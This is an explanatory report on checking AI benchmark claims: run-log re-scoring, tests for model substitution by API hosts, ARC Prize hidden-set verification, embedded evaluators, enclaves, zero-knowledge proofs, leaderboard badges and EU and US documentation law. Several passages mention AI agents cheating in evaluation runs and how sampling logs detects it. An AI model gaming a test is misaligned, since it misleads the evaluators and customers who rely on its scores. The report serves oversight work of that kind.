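The checker recomputes the score from the run record and then reads a sample of the runs, starting with the successes, to look for cheating. This takes almost no time on a test with short answers. Reading long agent logs takes much more time, but this kind of reading cut METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 by about half.

Re-scoring can't show that the record is complete or that the named model produced it. A tester who ran a benchmark five times and submitted only the best run would pass. Rerunning a random sample of items helps a little. Suppose a tester had replaced 5% of the model's answers with better ones. A sample of 60 items would contain at least one altered answer with a probability of

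$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

The checker would still have to recognise it as altered, which is difficult when a model's answers vary from run to run.

### Running the test again after release

An outside group such as Epoch AI or Vals AI can buy access to a released model like any other customer and run the whole benchmark. The group pays for the tokens and the staff time to set up the test. A score that matches the reported one shows that customers can get the result with a documented setup. If the model saw public benchmark items in training, both scores will still be too high.

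A new run also relies on the service delivering the model it advertises. A hosting company could save money by substituting a smaller or compressed model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, then checks whether both sets of responses could have come from the same model. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), that work found that a third of the Llama services it audited deviated from the reference weights.

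The newer paper's own test needs only one token per response, because language models are bad at choosing at random and each is biased in its own way. In an invented example, a tester asks the trusted copy and the service 200 times each for a random number from 1 to 100. The trusted copy answers "42" 60 times and the service 24 times. The gap is 18 percentage points, or more than four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

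A different temperature or inference engine could also explain the gap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences between copies of the same model even at a reputable host. It also found that model equality testing missed real substitutions. The test rarely detected that a smaller model had been compressed, and with a larger model it did no better than chance when only 20% of the responses came from the substitute.

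*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for honest differences by adjusting for the temperature at which the service appears to run, then counts the responses that remain very unlikely for the advertised model. The test kept false alarms within its set limit on all 26 honest services tried, and it detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest host could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary traffic. Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no trusted copy to compare against. They can save responses during an evaluation and later test whether the service has changed, but they can't tell whether the service originally matched what the developer tested.

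### Running the test on hidden items

When a benchmark's owner runs the test on unpublished items, a model can't get a high score by memorising answers unless the items have leaked. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists a program called icecuber, which won a 2020 competition and scored 39% on the public tasks but only 17% on the hidden ones. ARC Prize now recognises a score as verified only if it comes from the hidden tasks and ARC Prize's own process.

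ARC Prize decides which commercial models to test, and normally chooses services that earn more than $10 million a month. The company must agree not to retain the test data. ARC Prize publishes the result within 30 days of the model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. Sponsors can't impose a longer delay.

ARC Prize has a separate procedure for programs from outside teams:

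1. The team releases its full solution as open source and reports its score on the public tasks.
2. ARC Prize's board decides whether to verify the claim and consults academics if needed.
3. Staff read the code to make sure that it doesn't log sensitive information or contact unknown services.
4. They open the team's notebook, replace the public tasks with hidden ones and run it, with limits of 12 hours and $10,000.
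5. They accept the score if it is close enough to the public one. The largest acceptable gap is 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

Icecuber would fail under these rules because of its 22-point gap. ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 of the team's costs for a new high score.

The remaining weakness is that the semi-private tasks could leak, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company's servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this carries some risk. Besides the agreements on data retention, ARC Prize releases a new benchmark version roughly every year. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of a leak. This works for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, but ARC Prize describes the public ARC-AGI-3 games in its policy as harder than the semi-private ones.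 If so, a leak would raise the semi-private score, which is already higher, and widen the gap.

ARC Prize also has a fully private set, which it uses for its competition. Testing a model such as GPT-6 Astra on it would expose the tasks, because Astra runs only on servers that OpenAI controls or has approved.

### Testing before release

An evaluator who tests a model before release can influence the decision to release it and may see things customers never will. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. Government institutes also test models before release, sometimes with private partners. In February 2025, Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced a scheme in which developers could volunteer for one set of tests and share the results with a network of national institutes.

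Typically, the developer and the evaluator agree on access and publication rules, the evaluator tests a near-final version of the model, and the developer checks the draft report for secrets. The result applies to the version tested, so if the developer changes the model or its safeguards before launch, somebody has to repeat at least part of the test.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

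NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to level 2 |

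SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. NDTV gives no comparable details for OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators could find things that aren't in any submitted log, such as a bad result the company never published. But METR's agreement covers risks, incidents and safety practices, so readers shouldn't assume that METR has checked the benchmark scores in Anthropic's launch posts. Six people also can't check everything, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

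### Review by competitors

MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its results matter commercially to chip makers, so they have a strong reason to look for mistakes in one another's claims. MLCommons, the industry group behind MLPerf, uses this incentive by having submitters review each other's work.

In MLPerf, companies submit their results with the code and a description of the system. Other submitters can file objections and are expected to discuss them with the company concerned. Submitters can exclude a deceptive result by a two-thirds vote. The rules also include a warning to reviewers not to argue over details just to disqualify a competitor.

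Some results also get an audit. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Audit Guidelines*, the auditor compares the hardware with the submitted description, checks that the software is identical, and reproduces the result with the submitted code. The company must explain any discrepancy in writing. A company may also use an MLPerf test without submitting the result for review, but the *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* then require it to disclose that the result is unverified.

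This process provides expert scrutiny without a large staff of evaluators, but it takes up the competitors' time. It does not establish whether the test measures anything useful, and companies have little reason to object to a lenient rule that benefits them all. AI developers could adopt much of this process for model scores. They would have to show competitors their prompts, scaffolds and run records, but not their weights. The requirement to label unreviewed results would be the easiest part to copy.

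### Proving which model and test ran

Many of these checks fail because the developer won't share its weights and the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the test items. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators particularly badly.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which software the enclave is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model as follows:

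1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the items.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs an attestation that covers both.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the software's hash (its checksum) with the published one.
4. The developer encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test.
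5. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces one overall score.
6. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, test code and items. This statement goes into a public log.
7. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the software compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ.

The last step addresses a problem that ordinary verification leaves open, because it ties the score to the model that customers actually use.

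The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CPUs because the enclave they chose doesn't support GPUs. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens with the enclave, $2.61 on CPUs without it, and $0.12 on a GPU without it. The enclave raised the price 2.2-fold, and the full system cost about 48 times as much as normal GPU use. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for CPUs without the enclave.) They also had to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU and the full-precision version scored 58.9% on the GPU, so a buyer of the full-precision version would not have an attested score for the model they bought.

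GPUs with built-in enclaves reduce the overhead a lot. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured delays about 21% longer for one small model and 27–30% longer for a larger one. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for one with 70 billion. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers secure containers, reports an overhead of 33–38% for GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, but that test also recorded the model's internal activity. All of these overheads would be acceptable for an evaluation, since a tester runs it only a few times.

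In 2026, Google let outside groups test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential prompts that Google couldn't see, as Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). This was the first double-blind evaluation with real secrets on both sides. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

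The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evaluators couldn't inspect some of the code that ran the model because it was proprietary. Outsiders also can't rebuild the exact operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. CAISI, a US government centre, has since agreed to research such methods with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*).

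### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on trusting a chip maker. It lets a developer show that a model with a particular hash produced a particular output, without revealing the weights. The scheme by South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, has four steps:

1. The developer converts the model into a long list of elementary calculations and generates two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
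2. The developer runs the model on the test items in the normal way and stores the inputs and outputs.
3. For each output, the developer computes a proof that the committed model produced it. The developer publishes the proofs together, either with the outputs or with only the total score.
4. A customer who doubts a later answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from the same model.

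Anyone can check a proof in seconds, but making one takes far longer. The table combines results from South and colleagues, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Their hardware and input lengths differ, so only the rough scale is comparable.

| Model | Time to make one proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT (250,000 parameters) | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
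| GPT-2 Small | 104 seconds | Not included |
| GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds | Not included |
| Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

If each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions needed one proof like the one for Llama-2-7B, producing them in sequence would take about 21 hours. That might be acceptable for a small model, but leading models are far larger and write long answers. Agent tests are even harder to verify, because the proof would also have to cover what the tools and the environment did. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a scheme that takes milliseconds, but it replaces the cryptographic guarantee with an assumption about how well different models can be told apart by their internal activity.

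For leading models, enclaves are therefore the more practical option for now. But a genuine attestation or proof can still mislead, because a developer could test many versions and publish only the best. Trask and colleagues note that one company did this with 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. Requiring every run to appear in the public log would help. If a system releases only a total score, outsiders also can't re-score the answers or find broken items, so the evaluator should arrange to receive the item results as well.

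### Threats to an evaluator's independence

An evaluator can follow a sound procedure and still have reasons to please the developer, most obviously money. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, described by Tom's Guide, that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it names all donors, gives them no say over tests, and excludes staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about that company. An academic panel reviews ARC Prize's methods, but not each result.

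Early access can make evaluators dependent on developers even without payment. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may worry about being left out next time. Developers' control over publication threatens independence more directly. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. METR responded by proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the final agreement lets METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

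A developer may also have seen the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI, had access to most of the original problems and their solutions. That access makes OpenAI's scores harder to trust than those of a company without it, although it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the material. Epoch AI held back the solutions to some problems as a check. Such a set has to be fairly large. With 50 problems and a score of about 40%, the standard error is 7 points, so only a large advantage on the other problems would be detectable.

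Many speakers at a 2024 workshop called for "safe harbors" that would legally protect outside evaluators, along with common terms and more standardised procedures, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Evaluators with such protection would depend less on a developer's goodwill.

### Should outside bodies run every benchmark quoted at release?

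A more ambitious proposal is to have an outside body run the benchmarks that developers quote in launch posts. At least a week before release, a developer would give this body access to a near-final model and list the benchmarks it wanted to quote. The body would run them with a standard method and publish the results at launch. If the developer preferred its own scaffold, readers would get both scores. The testers would be nonprofits funded by developers, governments and donors. They would not depend on any single funder, and developers would have no seats on their boards.

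The proposal uses crash testing as one model. Euro NCAP has published safety ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. They complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Euro NCAP has often changed its tests since then, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

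The comparison with car crash tests is limited because designing a car to do well in a crash test usually makes it safer, while training a model on test items may raise only its score. Outside testing on public benchmarks would therefore make the setup consistent but would not solve contamination.

Financial auditing is the other model. The United States developed common accounting rules after the Great Depression, and in 2002, after further scandals, it created a public board to oversee auditors. This history suggests that independent evaluators would themselves need supervision, particularly if developers help pay them.

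The practical objections differ in strength:

- **Leakage:** Sending private items to a developer's servers exposes them. Double-blind testing could reduce this risk, but it is still at the pilot stage.
- **Delay:** A week is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model, but a late fix to the model could require new tests.
- **Cost:** ARC Prize's 12 listed results for GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000 in total, for one model on one benchmark. A launch post may quote dozens of benchmarks, though most are much cheaper to run.
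- **Weak elicitation:** An outside body may not know how to get the best out of a new model. OpenAI now gives evaluators advice on this and asks them to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex. Publishing both scores, as the proposal allows, would largely meet this objection.
- **Too few evaluators:** Only a small number of groups can run difficult agent tests well, and several companies may release models in the same month.

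The last objection is the most serious, because money alone can't quickly produce experienced evaluators. Outside evaluation could reasonably start with the ten or so benchmarks that developers quote most often. Until outside bodies are ready to run them, developers could agree on a common method and publish results for their current and older models in a joint report. Large customers could speed up the change by requiring an outside evaluation before they sign a contract.

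## Using leaderboards that mix self-reported and verified scores

Few people collect scores from launch posts and outside tests themselves. Most look at a leaderboard, which may put both kinds of score in the same column. Leaderboards get their numbers in different ways:

| Origin of the scores | Examples | Main risk for readers |
|---|---|---|
| The board runs the tests | HELM, Artificial Analysis, Vals AI, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard | A single setup may underrate some models |
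| Outside teams submit results and the board checks them | ARC Prize, for outside teams' programs | The check may be narrow |
| Anyone submits results, with no check required | Community scores on Hugging Face | Errors and selective reporting |
| The board copies scores from announcements | Morph's table of SWE-bench Verified scores | Every row may have a different setup |
| Mixed | Epoch AI's benchmarking hub, Evaluation Cards | Readers may compare unlike scores |

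Two well-known leaderboards have closed, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran its own tests, and Papers with Code, which collected results from research papers and closed in 2025. The Open LLM Leaderboard started in summer 2023 and, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, had covered more than 7,500 models by the time a second version with six benchmarks appeared.

### How four current boards mark their scores

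| Board | Who produced the score | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hub | Keeps its own runs and outside results in separate tables, with a source link for each outside result | Published settings for its own runs, and logs of the answers for most of them |
| Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified board | Vals AI ran every test | Scaffold, cost, tokens and time per task |
| Hugging Face's benchmark boards | Badges on each result | One test definition per benchmark, plus an optional note on each score |
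| Evaluation Cards | Labels developers' and independent results, and never merges them | A list of the settings missing for each result |

A source link shows where a score came from, but not that the leaderboard's maintainers verified it. Epoch AI says it has less insight into outside results than into its own, and relies on the benchmarks' creators to check submissions.

### Hugging Face's badges

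In February 2026, Hugging Face introduced a system for collecting scores from the whole community (Hugging Face, *Community Evals*, 2026). A benchmark's maker adds a file that defines the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, the file specifies the required answer format and the grader, o3-mini. Hugging Face then gathers all the scores for each benchmark from individual models' pages.

Developers can add scores to their own models' pages. Anyone else can propose a score through a pull request, which is a request to change the page's files. The score appears even if the developer has not approved it.

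Hugging Face requires only the benchmark, the task and the score from submitters. The dataset version, source, date and notes on the setup are optional. If a submitter leaves out the date, Hugging Face uses the time of submission, so an old score can look new.

Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists four badges:

| Badge | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect | Whether another run would give the same score, and whether this was the best of several runs |
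| Community | The score is in a pull request that is still open | Whether the score is right |
| Source | The entry links to logs or another source | Whether anyone has checked the source |
| Leaderboard | The entry links to the benchmark | Everything about how the score was obtained |

The launch post says that verified badges "prove that the results can be reproduced", but the condition for earning one requires only one run. The badge is still useful because it makes an invented score much less likely. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes the badge as a sign of independent verification, but the published condition doesn't require anyone other than the developer to start the run.

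The community badge applies only while the pull request is open. After the developer accepts the score, readers may need to check the page's edit history to learn that an outsider submitted it. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) explains that this history shows who changed each score and when.

Developers can also close a pull request or hide a result on their own model's page, so a lack of bad scores is weak evidence that nobody has measured any. Hugging Face acknowledges that the system won't stop developers from training on test items, but hopes it will show who tested what, and how.

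The EvalEval Coalition's site uses a similar mark with a different meaning. According to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, organisations that submit data through their Hugging Face account get a "verified checkmark" on the site. The mark confirms who sent the score, so a developer's self-reported score could have it without any outside test.

### What mixing does to a composite score

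A composite score combines several benchmarks into one number, which can hide where each result came from. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers 264 models and draws on 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' scores for the other 14.

Epoch AI first puts the scores on a common scale. If random guessing would get a share *g* of the answers right and the highest possible score is *c*, a score *s* becomes

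$$s' = \frac{s-g}{c-g}$$

Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 70% to 60% on a four-choice test without errors. Correcting for faulty items raises a score of 30% to 50% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, where Epoch AI puts the error rate at 40%. Neither correction accounts for a developer testing its model under a favorable setup.

Most of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks are older tests, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so self-reporting probably affects the index more for models from 2023 and 2024 than for the newest ones. If the older models' scores were too high, the index would understate progress since then.

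A model needs only four scores to enter the index, so one score can have a lot of influence. Epoch AI also takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and host, so a model tested in many settings has more chances of a lucky result.

A plain average of three tests shows how one self-reported score can change a ranking. The three models here are invented, and all the scores are independent except A's on test 1:

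| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% (developer) | 70% | 60% | 65.0% |
| B | 60% | 68% | 64% | 64.0% |
| C | 58% | 66% | 65% | 63.0% |

If an independent tester measures 55% for A on test 1, A's average falls to 61.7% and it drops from first place to last.

Gaps of this size do occur. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, so the 65% may be a genuine score in a better setup. But B and C might also have done better in their developers' setups. If their developers had reported ten points more on test 1, the averages would be 67.3% for B, 66.3% for C and 65.0% for A. So A leads when the table mixes developers' and independent scores for test 1, but comes last when the table uses either kind alone.

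### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards to show where public scores come from and what information they lack. The results come from Every Eval Ever, the shared database described earlier, the benchmark descriptions from Auto-BenchmarkCards, and the model details from two public catalogues. The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the main text gives 101,955 and 12. These differences are too small to affect the findings.

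The software splits each database record into single results and matches different names for the same model or benchmark. It then places each score in a hierarchy of family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For example, it turns one HELM record for GPT-4o into five benchmark scores and a mean, which it labels as a summary so that nobody counts it as a sixth benchmark.

Readers then see four signals:

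| Signal | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone rerun the test? | Flags a result if the temperature or maximum output length is missing; agent tests also need the harness, plan and limits |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | Averages how many of 28 fields have an entry, with part marks for some |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Labels it as the developer's, independent or joint, and lists risks linked to the benchmark |
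| Comparability | Do the available scores agree? | Flags a gap above 5% of the metric's range |

For a metric that runs from $\mu_{\min}$ to $\mu_{\max}$, the comparability flag appears when

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{lowest score}}{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min}} > 0.05$$

These are the main findings:

- As mentioned earlier, 96.5% of results (50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric) lack at least one basic setting. The maximum output length is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent tests, the plan and limits are always missing.
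- The median benchmark has a completeness score of 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields.
- Only one party has reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark.
- Among 181 groups of scores from several organisations, 94 (51.9%) differ by more than the threshold.

The median completeness score is low mainly because the typical benchmark has no card in the database. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. On GPT-5's page, benchmarks with a card score 93% for completeness and those without one score 11%. The makers of a benchmark without a card may have documented it thoroughly elsewhere.

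Besides the 51.9% figure, the paper reports that scores diverge in 7.2% of pairs with several reporters, which would be about 65 of roughly 900. Most of these pairs probably don't have two scores on the same metric, so they can't show a disagreement. The 181 groups are the better basis for estimating how often comparable scores differ, but they are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the database.

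Some of the divergence may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold ignores. On AIME, two lucky answers are enough to exceed it.

Faulty matching can also create false disagreements. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names each for models, benchmarks and metrics, and found that the software had matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. In one of their examples, Llama 3.2 scores 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so these scores may belong to different models.

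Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, but for 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the benchmarks into categories by name alone. It classified JudgeBench, a test of AI graders, as a law benchmark. The researchers corrected this and 16 other labels.

### Is a missing field really missing?

The 96.5% figure is the share of results with settings missing from the database, and some published details seem not to have been entered there. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 states the token budget for one test. No agent result in the database recorded this kind of limit, although the database may not include that particular result. The HELM record for GPT-4o gives the harness version as "unknown", but HELM publishes prompts and outputs that could fill other gaps in the record. The share of results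 whose settings are unavailable anywhere is therefore probably below 96.5%, but two cases aren't enough to estimate how far below.

A proper check would mean taking a random sample of, say, 100 developers' results and looking for each missing setting in the original documents. Until someone does this, a blank is a reason to check the source, but it doesn't prove that the developer withheld anything. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* goes too far when it treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made".

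On the project's website, the EvalEval Coalition now reports that 78% of 134,652 combinations leave at least one setup item undisclosed, down from 96.5%. This drop doesn't show that developers have become more open, because the database has grown and the coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* now lists further items, such as harness version and number of attempts.

### Reading a board

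1. Find out who ran the test behind each row. Hugging Face's downloadable data includes the author, source, verification status and pull request number.
2. Look up what "verified" means on that board.
3. Rank developers' scores and independent scores separately, and keep both when a model has both.
4. Check that the rows share a benchmark version, scaffold and budget.
5. Find out whether the board shows the highest, newest or average score when it has several.
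6. Treat a blank as unknown, not as zero.
7. For a composite, recalculate the ranking without the self-reported scores. If the order changes, the composite can't settle which model is better.
8. Save the date and a copy of the table, because boards change. The EvalEval Coalition advises readers to cite the dated snapshot they used.

### Should every board have an audit trail?

Knowing who ran a test doesn't help much if the benchmark is faulty. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests check, how they limited leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also give a score for that part.

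His main example is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as its replacement, but withdrew that advice after its July audit found broken tasks there too. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published its finding without saying which tasks were broken.

An invented example shows why those labels matter. A benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 300 of them broken, and two models each pass 600, for a headline score of 60%. The first passes 90 broken tasks and 510 of the 700 sound ones, so it scores 72.9% on the sound tasks. The second passes 200 broken tasks and 400 sound ones, so it scores 57.1%. Nobody can calculate these scores on the sound tasks without knowing which tasks are broken.

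Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 reports a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but he notes that the post doesn't describe the benchmark's contents or how anyone checked them. A company could publish the results of an audit without releasing the tasks, though outsiders would still have to trust the auditor.

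Publishing the tests' hidden requirements could help developers tailor models to them, but a board could reduce this risk by publishing only task numbers and types of fault. The work of reviewing tasks is harder to avoid. OpenAI, for example, had five software engineers review each flagged task in SWE-Bench Pro. A small board could start by labelling the tasks that users have already reported as broken.

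## Meeting legal requirements and official standards

No law requires leaderboards to publish an audit trail, but developers of the most advanced models now have some legal duties to document their tests. The European Union (EU) regulator can demand details of a developer's methods, most of which stay confidential. US state laws rely more on public summaries.

| Instrument | Who | What, and from when | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
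|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, since 2 August 2025 | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Model evaluations, documented adversarial tests, incident reports, since 2 August 2025 | Incident reports go to the AI Office; it can request the rest | The same |
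| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | A model report before each model goes on the market | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A safety framework, and a report with each new model, since January 2026 | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, from 1 January 2027 | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
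| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | First duties from 1 January 2027; framework and annual audit from 1 January 2028 | The public sees the framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, while one with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €9 million.

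### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that offers one in the EU, must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The documentation must include the testing process and the evaluation results. These requirements are from the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, as of 27 July 2026.

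Providers must also prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their own products. It must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, though providers may protect trade secrets. These companies may therefore be able to get test information that the public can't.

Providers of open-source models don't need either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models.

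Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Its first section applies to all providers and its second only to those with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a copy of the Code's transparency chapter. Anyone preparing a filing has to read the annex itself, because Article 53 mentions testing only in general terms.

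Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page, providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The Code of Practice turns these general duties into a list. Independent experts wrote it, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

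The Safety and Security chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires a model report for each systemic-risk model. The report must include all evaluation results that help explain the model's systemic risks, and describe:

- how the developer ran the evaluations, and which tests and tasks they contained;
- how it scored them;
- how it elicited the model's abilities;
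- how the scores compare with human baselines, other versions of the model and other settings;
- what access and resources the internal and outside testers had.

It must also justify the decision to release the model and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. None of the public reports that Reed and colleagues scored included a comparable statement.

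The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a standard specific to elicitation, under which developers must minimise under-elicitation and match their elicitation to both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. A test with a small token budget would be hard to defend if attackers could easily use a larger one.

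The model report must come with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If an agent cheated in 8 of 80 runs, a random sample of five would have only a 42% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 91% for a sample of 20. For agent tests with many successes, the AI Office should routinely ask for the larger sample.

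The Code also gives outside evaluators some protection after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, get access through agreements that developers offer voluntarily.

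### The Commission's first requests

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so whether a model must comply yet depends on its release date as well as the company that provides it.

The Commission can now request documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission can have models independently evaluated, with access to source code.

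The European Commission used the first of these powers, requesting information, within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Commissioner Henna Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn.

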